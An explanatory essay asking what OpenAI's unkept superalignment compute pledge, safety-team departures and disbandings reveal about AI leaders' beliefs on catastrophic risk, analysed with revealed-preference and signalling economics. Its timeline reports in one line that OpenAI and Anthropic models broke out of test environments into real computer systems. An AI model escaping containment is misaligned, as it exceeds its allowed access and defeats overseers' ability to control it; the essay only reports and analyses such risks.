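# What safety-team funding and departures reveal about AI leaders' beliefs about risk

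## Why would anyone judge AI leaders' beliefs by how they treat their safety teams?

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology could end human life. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, joined more than 300 others in signing it on 30 May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, also signed. Five weeks later, OpenAI set up the superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem. It dissolved the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said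 the team never received the promised computing power.

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone should presumably be generous to the colleagues trying to prevent it. When they aren't, observers start to doubt that they believe it. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, similarly judged Anthropic by its conduct. According to Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, Calvin listed nine actions from the previous year that he thought undermined the company's safety commitments, and weighed which view of the company they fitted best. The same reasoning can count in a company's favour. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written three months after leaving a team leader's job at Anthropic, gives the company a good deal of credit for sacrifices such as delaying a training run.

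A company's safety budget seems harder to fake than its leaders' statements about risk. Warning of danger is easy and may even be profitable. The investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. If Sacks is right, Amodei's warnings are evidence of a commercial strategy and only weak evidence that he is afraid.

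The warnings have continued as the companies have grown. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay of about 20,000 words on AI's imminent risks. Kahn (2026) thought its remedies more valuable than its alarm in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. On 30 November Altman wrote that systems vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces the post. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, went further that month, telling an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

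### What a safety team needs

A frontier AI company trains and sells access to the most capable general-purpose AI models anyone can currently build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic's at $47 billion in May.

Alignment research is the attempt to make such models act as people intend. The companies have workable methods for today's models. The main one is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that this method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they will not reliably manage with a system much smarter than they are. Such a system is called a superintelligence, and OpenAI admitted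 in the same announcement that it had no way to steer one or prevent it from "going rogue". The Center for AI Safety uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean something different, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale.

Such work needs compute as well as clever people and time. Compute is the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, that a company can use to train, run and study AI models. OpenAI, for example, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems. It would search automatically for bad behaviour in a model and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.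 It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to find out whether the team's tests caught them. All of this requires training or running large models, so a team without compute cannot run the experiments, though it can still write theory.

Safety teams and product teams want the same chips. A chip running a safety experiment can't also train the company's next model or serve a paying customer, so somebody senior has to choose. Outsiders watch compute closely for this reason, and it is why OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute to a new safety team drew so much attention. Jan Leike, who was to lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

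Pay also affects who speaks. AI companies give staff a large part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that typically vests over several years. Employees who leave early lose the unvested part. Kahn reported in May 2024 that OpenAI made leavers sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company, and claimed the right to take back even the vested equity of anyone who broke it. Altman replied that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he would have it changed. Kahn's informants nonetheless insisted on anonymity, some because they feared losing their equity and others because they feared losing their jobs. Much of what the public knows about the superalignment team comes from people in that position.

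### The people

Altman has led OpenAI throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023 after the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed him. Greg Brockman, a cofounder, is its president and lost his position as board chairman at the same time. Mira Murati was chief technology officer. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, told the superalignment team that it could not have the extra chips it asked for. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led that team with Leike and voted to dismiss Altman. Leike had run OpenAI's earlier alignment work, and moved to Anthropic after he resigned. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, recounts that Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI until 2020. He then cofounded Anthropic and became its chief executive.

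Leike and Sutskever are credited with writing the announcement that contained the pledge. According to Kahn's sources, other executives, including Murati, turned down the team's requests for chips. Murati had signed the extinction statement. Neither she nor McGrew answered Kahn's request for comment. What "OpenAI" believed therefore depends on which people at the company one means.

### Main events, July 2023 to November 2026

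- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the superalignment team and its pledge of compute.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns after about a week of staff revolt; Sutskever leaves the board.
- Mid-May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resign within days of each other and OpenAI dissolves their team, as Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report.
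- 21 May 2024: Kahn reports that OpenAI never kept the pledge.
- June 2025: two watchdog groups publish "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documented concerns about the company's governance and safety culture.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, leaves Anthropic with a warning that the "world is in peril", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).
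- Early 2026: Anthropic removes a core safety commitment, an event covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.
- July 2026: OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announces his exit as the company merges safety with research, in the account of Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.
- July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, about a week apart, that their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems, as PBS later recalled.
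- 17 August 2026: news spreads of a Financial Times report that OpenAI has disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks; OpenAI denies it.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic over what SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes as "gambling with our lives".
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
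- 28 September 2026: OpenAI halts the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- Early October 2026: David Robinson, formerly in charge of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quits and publishes his criticism in The Atlantic, in the account of Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).
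- 19 November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares, raising $81 billion.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports; the same day Altman and Brockman call for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Five explanations

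When a leader warns of extinction, promises resources to prevent it, and then withholds them or closes the safety team, there are at least five possible explanations. The most obvious is that the leader has stopped believing the warning.

A *changed belief* means that the leader now thinks catastrophe less likely than before. A chief executive might pay for a large safety team because nobody knows how advanced models will behave, then watch three generations of models follow instructions and decide that the danger was overrated. Cutting the team would then be consistent with the executive's beliefs. Altman's and Amodei's public statements of November 2026 are evidence against this explanation, but the sceptic wants evidence beyond public statements.

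With *changed priorities*, a leader still thinks the danger is as great as before but gives more weight to revenue, competition or another aim. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the disputed claim that OpenAI broke up the team during a restructuring. The company was preparing to list its shares at the time, so the claim, if true, would be an example of changed priorities. The competing aim can also be a moral one. Zarkesh describes how people at Anthropic who trust their own company more than its rivals can come to see staying ahead as a moral duty, which makes a compromise on safety easier to justify. Someone who reasons this way may be as worried about the danger as before.

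A leader may also still believe the danger is real but no longer think a separate, long-term research team is the way to reduce it. When Heidecke's departure became known, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and influence decisions about models and launches earlier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Taken at face value, that is an argument for moving safety staff closer to the product, but a company that had lost interest in safety could use the same words.

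*Mismanagement* covers outcomes that nobody chose, because the promise was badly specified, never budgeted or lost in internal conflict. One of Kahn's sources said the superalignment team never learned whether its promised 20% of compute meant 20% every year, 5% every year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. An executive could therefore turn down a request and believe the company was keeping its pledge, while the team interpreted the pledge differently and thought it had been broken.

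The last case is the *insincere pledge*, a promise made for its effect on staff or the public with no intention of keeping it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, reads Anthropic's abandoned commitment roughly this way. She says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Sacks is suspicious of the warnings themselves, but a leader could sincerely fear extinction and still make a promise about compute that he had no plan to keep, perhaps to recruit researchers who shared the fear.

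These explanations can all be true. Altman might have changed his view of method while Murati was short of chips and nobody had written the pledge into a budget.

### What the difference means for trust

Kahn concluded that the unmet pledge puts OpenAI's other public commitments in doubt. How much doubt depends on why the pledge went unmet. If leaders now think the danger is small, we should expect them to relax other precautions too, though new evidence of danger might change their minds. If their priorities have changed, such evidence will have much less effect, because they already accept that the danger exists. They will keep a promise only until it becomes too burdensome, and a law or agreement that also binds competitors would help. OpenAI describes a similar problem when it says, according to NDTV Profit, that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow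 comparable standards.

If leaders have changed their view of how safety work should be done, an outsider learns little from counting safety teams. It is more useful to check whether the work continues elsewhere in the company and with how much compute. If a pledge was broken through mismanagement, the next one should name the quantity, the baseline, the dates and the person responsible. If the pledge was insincere from the start, it is sensible to ignore any promise that outsiders cannot verify.

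A regulator, an investor or a researcher with a job offer may soon have to judge what AI leaders believe, because the newest promises go beyond giving safety teams a share of chips. OpenAI now says that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Amodei, in his November essay, says that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends entirely on what he believes. If Anthropic keeps training, an outsider cannot tell from that alone whether Amodei still thinks safe AI is possible or has changed his mind and gone ahead anyway.

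## Can a budget decision show what a leader believes?

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists explain people's choices without relying on unobservable things such as utility, the value a person places on an outcome. His approach became known as revealed preference. When a shopper buys apples although she could have afforded pears, the economist infers that she prefers apples, and after enough purchases at different prices he can predict what she will buy next. People who infer from an underfunded safety team that its chief executive does not fear AI reason in much the same way, except that they are inferring his beliefs rather than his preferences.

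Some economists go further and hold that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Beck (2024) argues against them in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* with the example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would expect her to do it again. To infer what she wants, the observer has to know what she thought she was eating. Samuelson's theory assumes that shoppers know exactly what they are buying, but AI leaders don't, because nobody knows how much a given safety team reduces the chance of catastrophe.

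The problem remains when the choices are simple and the experimenter controls them. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Players often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people like fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) imagines six kinds of player, each either selfish or fair and each holding one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half. A selfish player offers half if he thinks smaller offers are too likely to be refused, but only a quarter if he thinks even an insulting offer has a reasonable chance. An offer of half could therefore come from a fair player or from a selfish one who fears refusal.

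Manski also describes the opposite mistake, in which a researcher assumes the wrong beliefs and misreads the values. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would earn them. A researcher who assumes they take their ability into account may conclude from their choices that they don't care about the earnings. Similarly, someone who is sure AI is extremely dangerous, and assumes Altman sees this too, can easily conclude that Altman doesn't care, when he may just expect a different outcome.

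### Why watching more choices does not help

Observing many choices might solve this problem. In 1954, Leonard Savage described a decision as a choice between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if they gave each state a probability and each outcome a utility, and always picked the act with the highest expected utility (the probability of each state times the utility of the outcome there, added up). He also proved that only one set of probabilities fits the choices. His theorem therefore seems to let an observer offer an AI executive thousands of bets and calculate how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

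The result depends on a convention that an outcome is worth the same whatever state the world is in. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, points out that Savage's consistency conditions do not imply this convention and that no choice within Savage's framework could test it. The convention is often harmless, since a thousand dollars is worth about the same whether or not it rains in Oslo. But it fails when the risk in question is human extinction, because neither money nor a lead over Google is worth anything to a chief executive if everyone is dead.

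If the value a person places on an outcome can depend on the state of the world, many different beliefs fit the same choices. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) gives a short proof. We can replace the probabilities that fit a person's choices with different ones, and multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. The new probabilities cancel out, so every expected utility stays the same and the person makes the same choices.

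One executive might give catastrophe a 10% chance and another 1%. They will still agree on every decision if the second gives ten times as much weight as the first does to what happens in a catastrophe, and about 9% less to what happens otherwise. Baccelli notes that an observer could even assume that everybody assigns the same probabilities and attribute all the differences in their conduct to their values. An observer also can't distinguish an executive who thinks catastrophe impossible from a fatalist, who thinks it quite possible but that nothing he does would make that world better or worse.

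Karni gives an example where this matters in practice. An employer knows exactly how a worker ranks his options but is wrong about what the worker believes. The employer then mispredicts how the worker will respond to new information, so the contract gives the worker the wrong incentives. A regulator who misjudges why an AI company neglects safety could write bad rules for the same reason.

### A small model of the safety budget

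A simple model makes the difficulty easier to see. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. A single leader divides a company's compute between a safety team and everything else. He chooses the team's share, s, to make this sum as large as possible:

G·ln(1 − s) + p·w·e·ln(s)

Here p is the probability that the leader gives to catastrophe, w is the weight he puts on preventing it, and e is the effect he thinks the team's work has. G is the value of compute elsewhere, for example in training the next commercial model. The logarithms (ln) give both uses diminishing returns, so a team's first thousand chips help it more than its tenth thousand. At the best split the leader gains nothing by moving another chip in either direction. That means G/(1 − s) = pwe/s, which gives

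s = pwe / (G + pwe)

For the leader to choose a share of 20%, pwe/G must be 0.25. For a share of 1.5%, it must be about 0.015, roughly one-sixteenth as large. The 1.5% is the middle of the 1 to 2% that the superalignment team reportedly received. The table starts from invented values that produce a share of 20% and changes one at a time.

| Only this changes | Value at a 20% share | Value at a 1.5% share | Corresponding explanation |
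|---|---|---|---|
| p, probability of catastrophe | 10% | 0.6% | changed belief |
| w, weight on preventing it | 100 | 6 | changed priorities |
| e, perceived effect of the team | 0.025 | 0.0015 | changed view of method |
| G, value of compute elsewhere | 1 | 16 | changed priorities |

An outsider who knows only the two shares can't tell which of these rows is right. Several of the factors may also have changed at once. If p, w and e each halve and G doubles, the share again falls to about 1.5%. The leader's estimate of the danger has then fallen from 10% to 5%, and few people would say the leader had stopped believing in it.

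The original 20% is no easier to interpret. Two leaders would choose the same share if one thought catastrophe ten times less likely than the other did but gave ten times the weight to preventing it. A leader who is 90% sure of catastrophe may still give the team only a tiny share of the chips if he thinks the team can do almost nothing to prevent it.

The figure of 16 depends on the logarithms. If the model used square roots instead, a roughly fourfold change would be enough, and p would only have to drop from 10% to about 2.5%. So 0.6% is not an estimate of anyone's belief. But with either function, p, w and e appear only as a product, so the outsider can't separate them.

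Insincerity is missing from the table because it doesn't require any of the four values to change. An insincere leader wanted to give the team 1.5% from the start and announced 20% for other reasons. The model doesn't apply to mismanagement, because nobody chose s. An outsider can still put 1.5% into the formula and calculate p, but the result won't be what anyone believes.

### Comparing different precautions

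The economist Jacques Drèze describes a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. An adviser who studies how the sailor bets on the voyage can't separate how likely he thinks each kind of damage is from how much he would mind it, because the two are multiplied together in his decisions. But the sailor can also take on a volunteer crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. These options change the probabilities but not how much he would mind the damage. By comparing his preferences across enough such options, the adviser can in principle work out both.

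AI leaders also have more than one precaution available. Suppose a leader cuts the alignment team but spends heavily to prevent theft of the company's models, and delays a profitable launch to allow more testing. A lower opinion of the team would explain this better than a sharp drop in his estimate of the probability of disaster. If he cuts every precaution at once, his opinion of one team can't fully explain the cuts. He may think the danger is smaller, care less about it, or have found a more valuable use for the money, and comparing his spending across precautions can't show which.

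How leaders respond to news about the danger looks like another promising test of their beliefs. Imagine two leaders who give their safety teams the same share. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 90%, but the worried one puts much less weight on preventing it. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The calm leader's estimate rises nearly fivefold, to about 5%, while the worried leader's rises only from 90% to 98%. If G stays the same, the calm leader should expand his safety budget a great deal and the worried one hardly at all.

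But G may not stay the same, because revenue is worth having only if the catastrophe does not happen. A leader who expects catastrophe should therefore care less about revenue. The budget then depends on the odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), and the news multiplies both leaders' odds by five, so they react identically. Karni proves more generally, within Savage's framework, that even someone who revises his beliefs perfectly in response to evidence does not thereby reveal his initial beliefs.

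Karni then shows that an observer can identify people's beliefs when they also influence what happens and the information they receive is varied enough. Drèze has a similar result, but concedes that most real situations won't meet its conditions. AI leaders obviously have some influence over events, but as Baccelli argues in a separate paper, influence alone isn't enough. Outsiders see only a few of these leaders' decisions a year and rarely learn what the alternatives were. Comparing precautions can make some explanations look less plausible, but it won't produce a probability.

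### Words, promises and what they cost

Manski's own remedy is to ask people. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents for the percent chance that they will lose their jobs, become victims of crime or die. One could ask AI executives for percentages too. The *Statement on AI Risk* contains no probability, so two people could sign it with very different estimates in mind. But AI executives may have more to gain from a misleading answer than ordinary survey respondents do, because investors, regulators and possible recruits hear what they say about extinction.

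Economists call a claim cheap talk when nobody can verify it and lying carries no direct penalty (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). Such talk can still be informative. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who acts on it. The sender discloses only a range in which the truth lies, and communication is more informative the closer the two parties' interests are. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when interests are shared, while directly opposed interests reduce talk to uninformative babbling.

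A simple version of the model shows why the ranges appear. An executive knows the true risk. A regulator considers every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely and wants precautions that match the true risk. The executive wants precautions that suit a risk ten percentage points higher, perhaps because strict rules would hurt his competitors. If he gave a precise figure, he would add ten points. The regulator would expect this and subtract ten, so the executive would add twenty, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from his figures.

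If an executive wants a regulator to act as though the risk were 10 percentage points higher than he believes, at best he can credibly tell the regulator whether it is above or below 30%. If he says "below", the regulator acts as though the risk were 15%, and if he says "above", 65%. An executive who knows that the risk is exactly 30% wants the regulator to act on 40%, halfway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either message. Anyone with a lower or higher figure does better by telling the truth. An executive who wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more could not communicate anything. So when Amodei or Altman warns that the risk is serious, he may be honest and still leave listeners with a wide range of possible beliefs.

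A statement is more credible when a liar would lose by making it. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, which *Strategic Information Transmission* (Koessler, 2008) illustrates with a few numbers. A worker is worth either 1 or 3 to an employer, who can't tell which. A course of study doesn't improve anyone's work, but it costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3. If employers pay graduates 3 and everyone else 1, an able worker who takes the course is left with 2, which is more than the 1 he would earn without it. A less able worker would be left with nothing, so he doesn't take it. Employers can then rely on the qualification, because only able workers gain by getting it.

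Compute that a company has actually given to a safety team resembles that course. In the budget model, any leader who raises the share from 1.5% to 20% gives up about 0.21G in opportunities elsewhere. A leader for whom pwe is 0.25G values the extra safety work at about 0.65G and will gladly make the change. A leader for whom pwe is only 0.015G values it at 0.04G, so he loses 0.17G overall. He might still do it if a reputation for caution were worth more than that to him, for instance in recruitment. Unless reputation is the reason, a company that gives a fifth of its compute to safety probably has leaders who value the work. We still can't tell whether they value it because p is high or because w or e is.

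OpenAI's 20% was a promise of future compute, which is different from compute already spent. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* contrasts sinking costs, which a person pays at once and can't recover, with tying hands, where a person is penalized only if they later break their word. These ideas come from the study of international relations, where a threat doesn't work if others suspect a bluff. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies them to AI and treats a public commitment to test models as a way of tying hands. A promise of future compute belongs in the same category, since a leader, sincere or not, spends nothing on the day of the announcement.

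The promise therefore gives the leader something to lose only if somebody will punish him for breaking it. Suppose he would gain 0.17G by breaking it and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will find out. He has a reason to keep it only if he would lose more than about 0.85G if exposed. Vague wording reduces that loss, because he can claim to have kept the promise. A non-disparagement clause backed by the threat of lost equity makes exposure less likely.

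OpenAI had both the clause and, if Kahn's source is right, the vague wording. Observers in July 2023 who took the pledge as strong evidence of OpenAI's fears were probably too generous. Breaking the pledge is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks, because a leader can abandon a promise that was easy to make after only a small change in what he believes or wants.

### Companies do not have one mind

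So far this section has treated one leader as making every decision. In a real company, several people make decisions, and they disagree. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which preferences are states of mind that people have and institutions lack, although observers can interpret some of an institution's behavior as choosing. On this view, saying that OpenAI believes in catastrophic risk is imprecise and can mislead.

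Suppose three executives vote on whether to fund a safety team. The first thinks AI is dangerous and the team would help. The second thinks AI is just as dangerous but the team is useless. The third admires the team but thinks the danger is imaginary. Only the first votes for funding, so the team loses two to one, even though a majority believes in the danger and a majority believes in the team. An outsider who concluded from the vote that the company's leaders dismiss the danger would be wrong about two of the three.

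Executives also bargain over budgets. If three executives want to give safety 20%, 4% and 1.5% of compute, they might settle on the average, 8.5%, which none of them thinks is right. The budget model would convert that figure into a probability of catastrophe that might not match what any of them believes.

At OpenAI, Sutskever and Leike wrote the pledge, while McGrew and, according to Kahn's sources, Murati refused the chips. Possibly none of the four changed their minds about the danger between July 2023 and May 2024. But Altman, the chief executive, could presumably have settled the dispute in the team's favour. If he knew about the refusals, letting them stand was his decision, and we would still have to work out why he made it.

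### Building something you fear

Sceptics also argue that a person who thought AI might kill everyone would not build it, whatever the safety budget.

A leader might answer that somebody less careful will build AI anyway. Say he thinks his own company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival would have a 20% chance, and the rival is 90% likely to go ahead if he doesn't. The risk is then 18% if he stays out and 10% if he builds and that stops the rival from building, so on these figures a leader who is afraid of AI should build it.

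The argument assumes that his company would replace the rival. If he builds and the rival remains 90% likely to build too, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 26%, which is higher than if he stayed out. Building would then reduce the total risk only if it also cut the rival's risk from 20% to just under 10%. He might achieve that by developing safety methods that the rival copies, or by winning support for regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all building advanced AI at the same time, so replacement looks like the less realistic assumption. But a leader can sincerely believe that his company would replace a rival, in which case building AI doesn't prove that he considers it safe.

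The argument also works only if his company is more careful than its rivals, so it is a poor excuse for underfunding a safety team. Competition can still push him to underfund one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) mentions the possibility that AI development is a collective action problem, in which competition keeps even well-intentioned companies from adopting better practices. In the budget model, competition raises G even for a leader who, like the Anthropic staff Zarkesh describes, wants to stay ahead for safety's sake. To an outsider, his cuts will look the same as cuts made for revenue.

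A leader's attitude to rules is partial evidence of why he is building AI. If he builds it only because others will, he should welcome limits that bind all of them, even if his company would lose its lead. If he mainly wants to win, he has reason to resist such limits, unless he expects his competitors to find them harder to meet, as Sacks suspects Amodei does.

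## What did OpenAI promise its superalignment team, and what did the team receive?

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling such a system. It conceded that it might fail, and said that to succeed, its solution would have to convince other researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

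OpenAI said that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. People disagree about what this promise required. The statement doesn't specify how much compute 20% was, when researchers would get it, or which researchers would.

### What the words could mean

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", so anything it acquired later did not count. South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI going rogue* leaves out "to date" in its paraphrase, so a reader could think that OpenAI would give superalignment a fifth of all the compute it acquired until 2027.

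"Secured" is vague too. Kahn takes it to mean the compute OpenAI had available at the time. But OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), points out in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that AI companies have to commit to computing power years before they can use it. If OpenAI was also counting capacity it had ordered but not yet received, it promised more than Kahn assumes.

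The schedule was just as unclear. Kahn's source thought the pledge could mean 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI was running 100 units of compute in July 2023. At 20% each year, the team would have 20 units in each of the four years. At 5% each year, it would have 5 units and could do only a quarter as much computing overall. If OpenAI delivered most of the compute in the fourth year, the team would have 1 or 2 units for three years and then 14 to 17, the same total as 5 units a year.

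OpenAI was also inconsistent about who would get the compute. The top of the announcement introduced the new team and dedicated the compute to "this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Someone who joined the team after reading the first passage would reasonably have expected the team to get the compute. The second passage lets OpenAI count work done elsewhere in the company toward the commitment.

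OpenAI also did not promise that all of the compute would be extra. Leike said at the time that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire. Those researchers presumably already had some compute, and the announcement did not rule out counting it towards the 20%.

### A fixed amount in a growing company

OpenAI's promise was tied to its compute in July 2023, so the promised amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If OpenAI started with 100 units and its capacity triples every year, it has 300 units after one year and 900 after two. The promised 20 units are then 6.7% of the company's compute after one year and 2.2% after two. A quarter of that, five units, is only 1.7% after one year. The team could therefore have received exactly what OpenAI promised and still have had less than 2% of the company's compute by the summer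 of 2024.

Trebling is a realistic assumption, because Friar published three years of figures for OpenAI's computing capacity, and it grew about threefold each year. The figures give the electrical power of its data centres in gigawatts (GW). The last two columns of the table apply the pledge to them.

| Year | OpenAI's capacity | 20% of 2023 capacity, as a share of that year's | 5% of 2023 capacity, as a share of that year's |
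|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

These are the company's own figures, from a post arguing that revenue follows compute. They are annual, so none is specific to July 2023. Power is an imperfect measure of compute because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. A fixed set of 2023 chips would therefore make up an even smaller share of OpenAI's calculations in 2025 than of its power.

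Because capacity was growing, OpenAI could also have kept its promise by leaving most of the compute until the final year, with almost no effect on its other work. If capacity kept tripling, it would be 2,700 units at the start of the fourth year, in July 2026, and the remaining 14 to 17 units would be about 0.5 to 0.6% of that. But the researchers would have waited three years for most of the compute they needed for a four-year project.

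### What the team got

All six of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their accounts, but OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment.

The sources also said that the team's regular compute allocation was far below the pledge. OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, so keeping a four-year promise would have meant upholding it in about 16 reviews. Between reviews, OpenAI's researchers can request "flex" compute, which is extra capacity for new projects. The sources said the superalignment team repeatedly asked for it and the company's leadership routinely refused. McGrew delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Kahn does not report whether Altman took part.

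OpenAI had not promised anyone flex compute, so refusing it did not in itself break the pledge. The refusals matter because the team's total compute was so low. If the sources are right, the refusals show that senior people knew the team wanted more and chose not to provide it.

Leike supports part of this account under his own name. When he resigned, he wrote that over "the past few months" his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", though he gave no figure and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, but a sixth said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since the shortage could have begun in July and worsened in November, but if the sixth source is right, the fight over Altman did not start it.

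The team also lost much of the leadership OpenAI had promised it. In the announcement, OpenAI said Sutskever had made superalignment his core research focus. According to some reports, he continued to lead the team remotely after the November crisis, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. If Kahn's sources are right, he led the team for less than five months.

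About 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI dissolved it, just over ten months into its planned four years. Kahn mentions one paper, which the team released in December 2023. In its experiments, a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising a superintelligence. According to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

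OpenAI supported some superalignment research outside the company. Its nonprofit gave the University of California, Berkeley, a $950,000 grant for this work in 2024, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports in a passage about that year's public tax data. The grant is better documented than almost all of OpenAI's other spending on superalignment, but it is small. The New Yorker has estimated that the compute OpenAI pledged was potentially worth more than $1 billion, about a thousand times as much.

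### The figure of 1 to 2%

That estimate comes from a long investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in 2026. They also gave the first specific figure for what the team received. TheZvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage, in which four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that its actual resources were between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Tech Brew also reports the share and the old hardware, but it is summarising the same investigation, so it isn't independent support.

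The four people are anonymous, like Kahn's six, and some of them may be the same people, so the two investigations may have fewer than ten sources between them. Still, the investigations are consistent, and the later one is more precise. Kahn's article also includes the figure of 1 to 2%, but only as a source's example of how OpenAI might have scheduled the compute, not as a report of what the team received.

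The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving its better chips for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. In the passage that TheZvi quotes, the denial follows the claim about better chips, not the figure of 1 to 2%, so we shouldn't read it as a denial that the team received so little. OpenAI may have challenged that figure elsewhere.

The old chips do not by themselves show that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI had pledged a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and some of those chips were bound to be among its oldest by 2024. It could have kept the promise with old hardware alone, if it supplied enough. The quality of the chips may be better evidence of how OpenAI ranked the team's work, but the researchers and the company disagree about that ranking, and neither side has published records.

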